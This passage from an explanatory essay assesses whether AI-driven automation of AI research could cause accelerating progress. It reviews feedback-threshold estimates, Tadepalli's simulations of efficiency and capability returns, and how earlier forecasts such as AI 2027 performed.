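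There is some evidence that feedback is getting stronger. In tests of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's figure is harder to interpret. It suggests that the company finds AI research labour valuable, but that labour is also an input, so if progress doesn't speed up to match, the return to research falls.

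Anthropic's staff reported a doubling of output in the October polls. If taken at face value, that would pass the 15% threshold provided the newest internal model is less than five ECI points ahead of Claude Mythos 5. The polls are too weak to show that the threshold has been passed, but they show how quickly that assessment could change.

Even feedback above the threshold may speed up progress only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the compute, making one infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. AI might, for instance, quickly optimise the low-level code that runs on chips but make little progress on new model designs, which are slower and more expensive to test.

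Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the Transformer. In that case, a burst of discoveries on a fixed number of chips would soon stop producing gains. More revenue could buy more chips and keep the loop going, but data centres take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

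### Efficiency and capability as separate limits

Many weak researchers can't always replace one good one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, late October 2026) includes this limit in a model. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

For progress to accelerate without more chips or staff, research into AI's efficiency and research into its capability must each have a return above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its share of the work almost instantly, and progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates.

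| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The efficiency return of 1.07 is close to the 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use, and it plays the same role as r in the growth equation. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would take about 5% less time than the last. It would take 46% more time at the low end of the range and 65% less at the high end. Earlier estimates that Tadepalli collects also fall on both sides of 1, with 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

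Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of simulations, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on efficiency growth. None of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by about a factor of ten. Cotra's largest error concerned a related but different quantity, because she was forecasting the compute needed to train a model, while Tadepalli's efficiency is mainly about the compute needed to run one.

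Tadepalli's estimate of the capability return is less reliable than it looks. He calculates it from METR's 50% time horizon, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none longer. He uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He argues that the 80% horizon would give the same result because it has grown just as fast.

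That was true in METR's original study, but the 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's 2026 records of real research work doubles about every year and a half. Putting that rate into Tadepalli's formula lowers the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is below the threshold. The 80% estimate is rough, but it shows that the conclusion depends on how reliable AI must be before people stop doing a task themselves.

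Tadepalli's result, which may seem more favourable to an explosion than that of Cunningham and colleagues, answers a different question. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether feedback was strong enough for an explosion over the past two years. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends continued, so feedback could be too weak today and still pass the threshold later. His model also leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both returns are above 1.

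### How recent forecasts have done

The best-known forecast built on such feedback is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, its forecast of how much AI would speed up research did poorly. The group explains that it had overestimated the speedup at the start of the year. After the scenario came out, a METR study found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2025, the speedup had reached about the level the group had assumed for the start of the year.

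On that account, the forecast was less than a year too early and may have had the growth rate about right, so the group considers the low grade arguably unfair. The group also acknowledges that its estimate of the speedup has a very wide margin of error. Forecasting a bend in the curve requires knowing how strong the feedback is at the start, which nobody had measured well.

Experts have made the opposite error on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and experienced forecasters, found that its median expert had underestimated recent gains. Extending the existing trend would have given a better forecast on at least one important measure. Between the first reasoning models and GPT-5, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose by 14.8 points a year. Extending that trend from August 2025 gives a top score of about 162 in June 2026, almost exactly what Claude Fable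 5 scored.

The same method would have failed in April 2024, when the record had risen by little more than a point over the previous year and was about to rise much faster. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* counts only two such bends in recent AI history, in training compute around 2010 and in time horizons around 2024. If bends are that rare, extending a straight line works well for forecasting the next year but poorly for the next twenty.

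Some forecasters have estimated the chance of another acceleration. In a pilot survey METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. METR later found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which makes those odds look somewhat low, but the finding covers only one company's models and is based on benchmark scores instead of effective compute.
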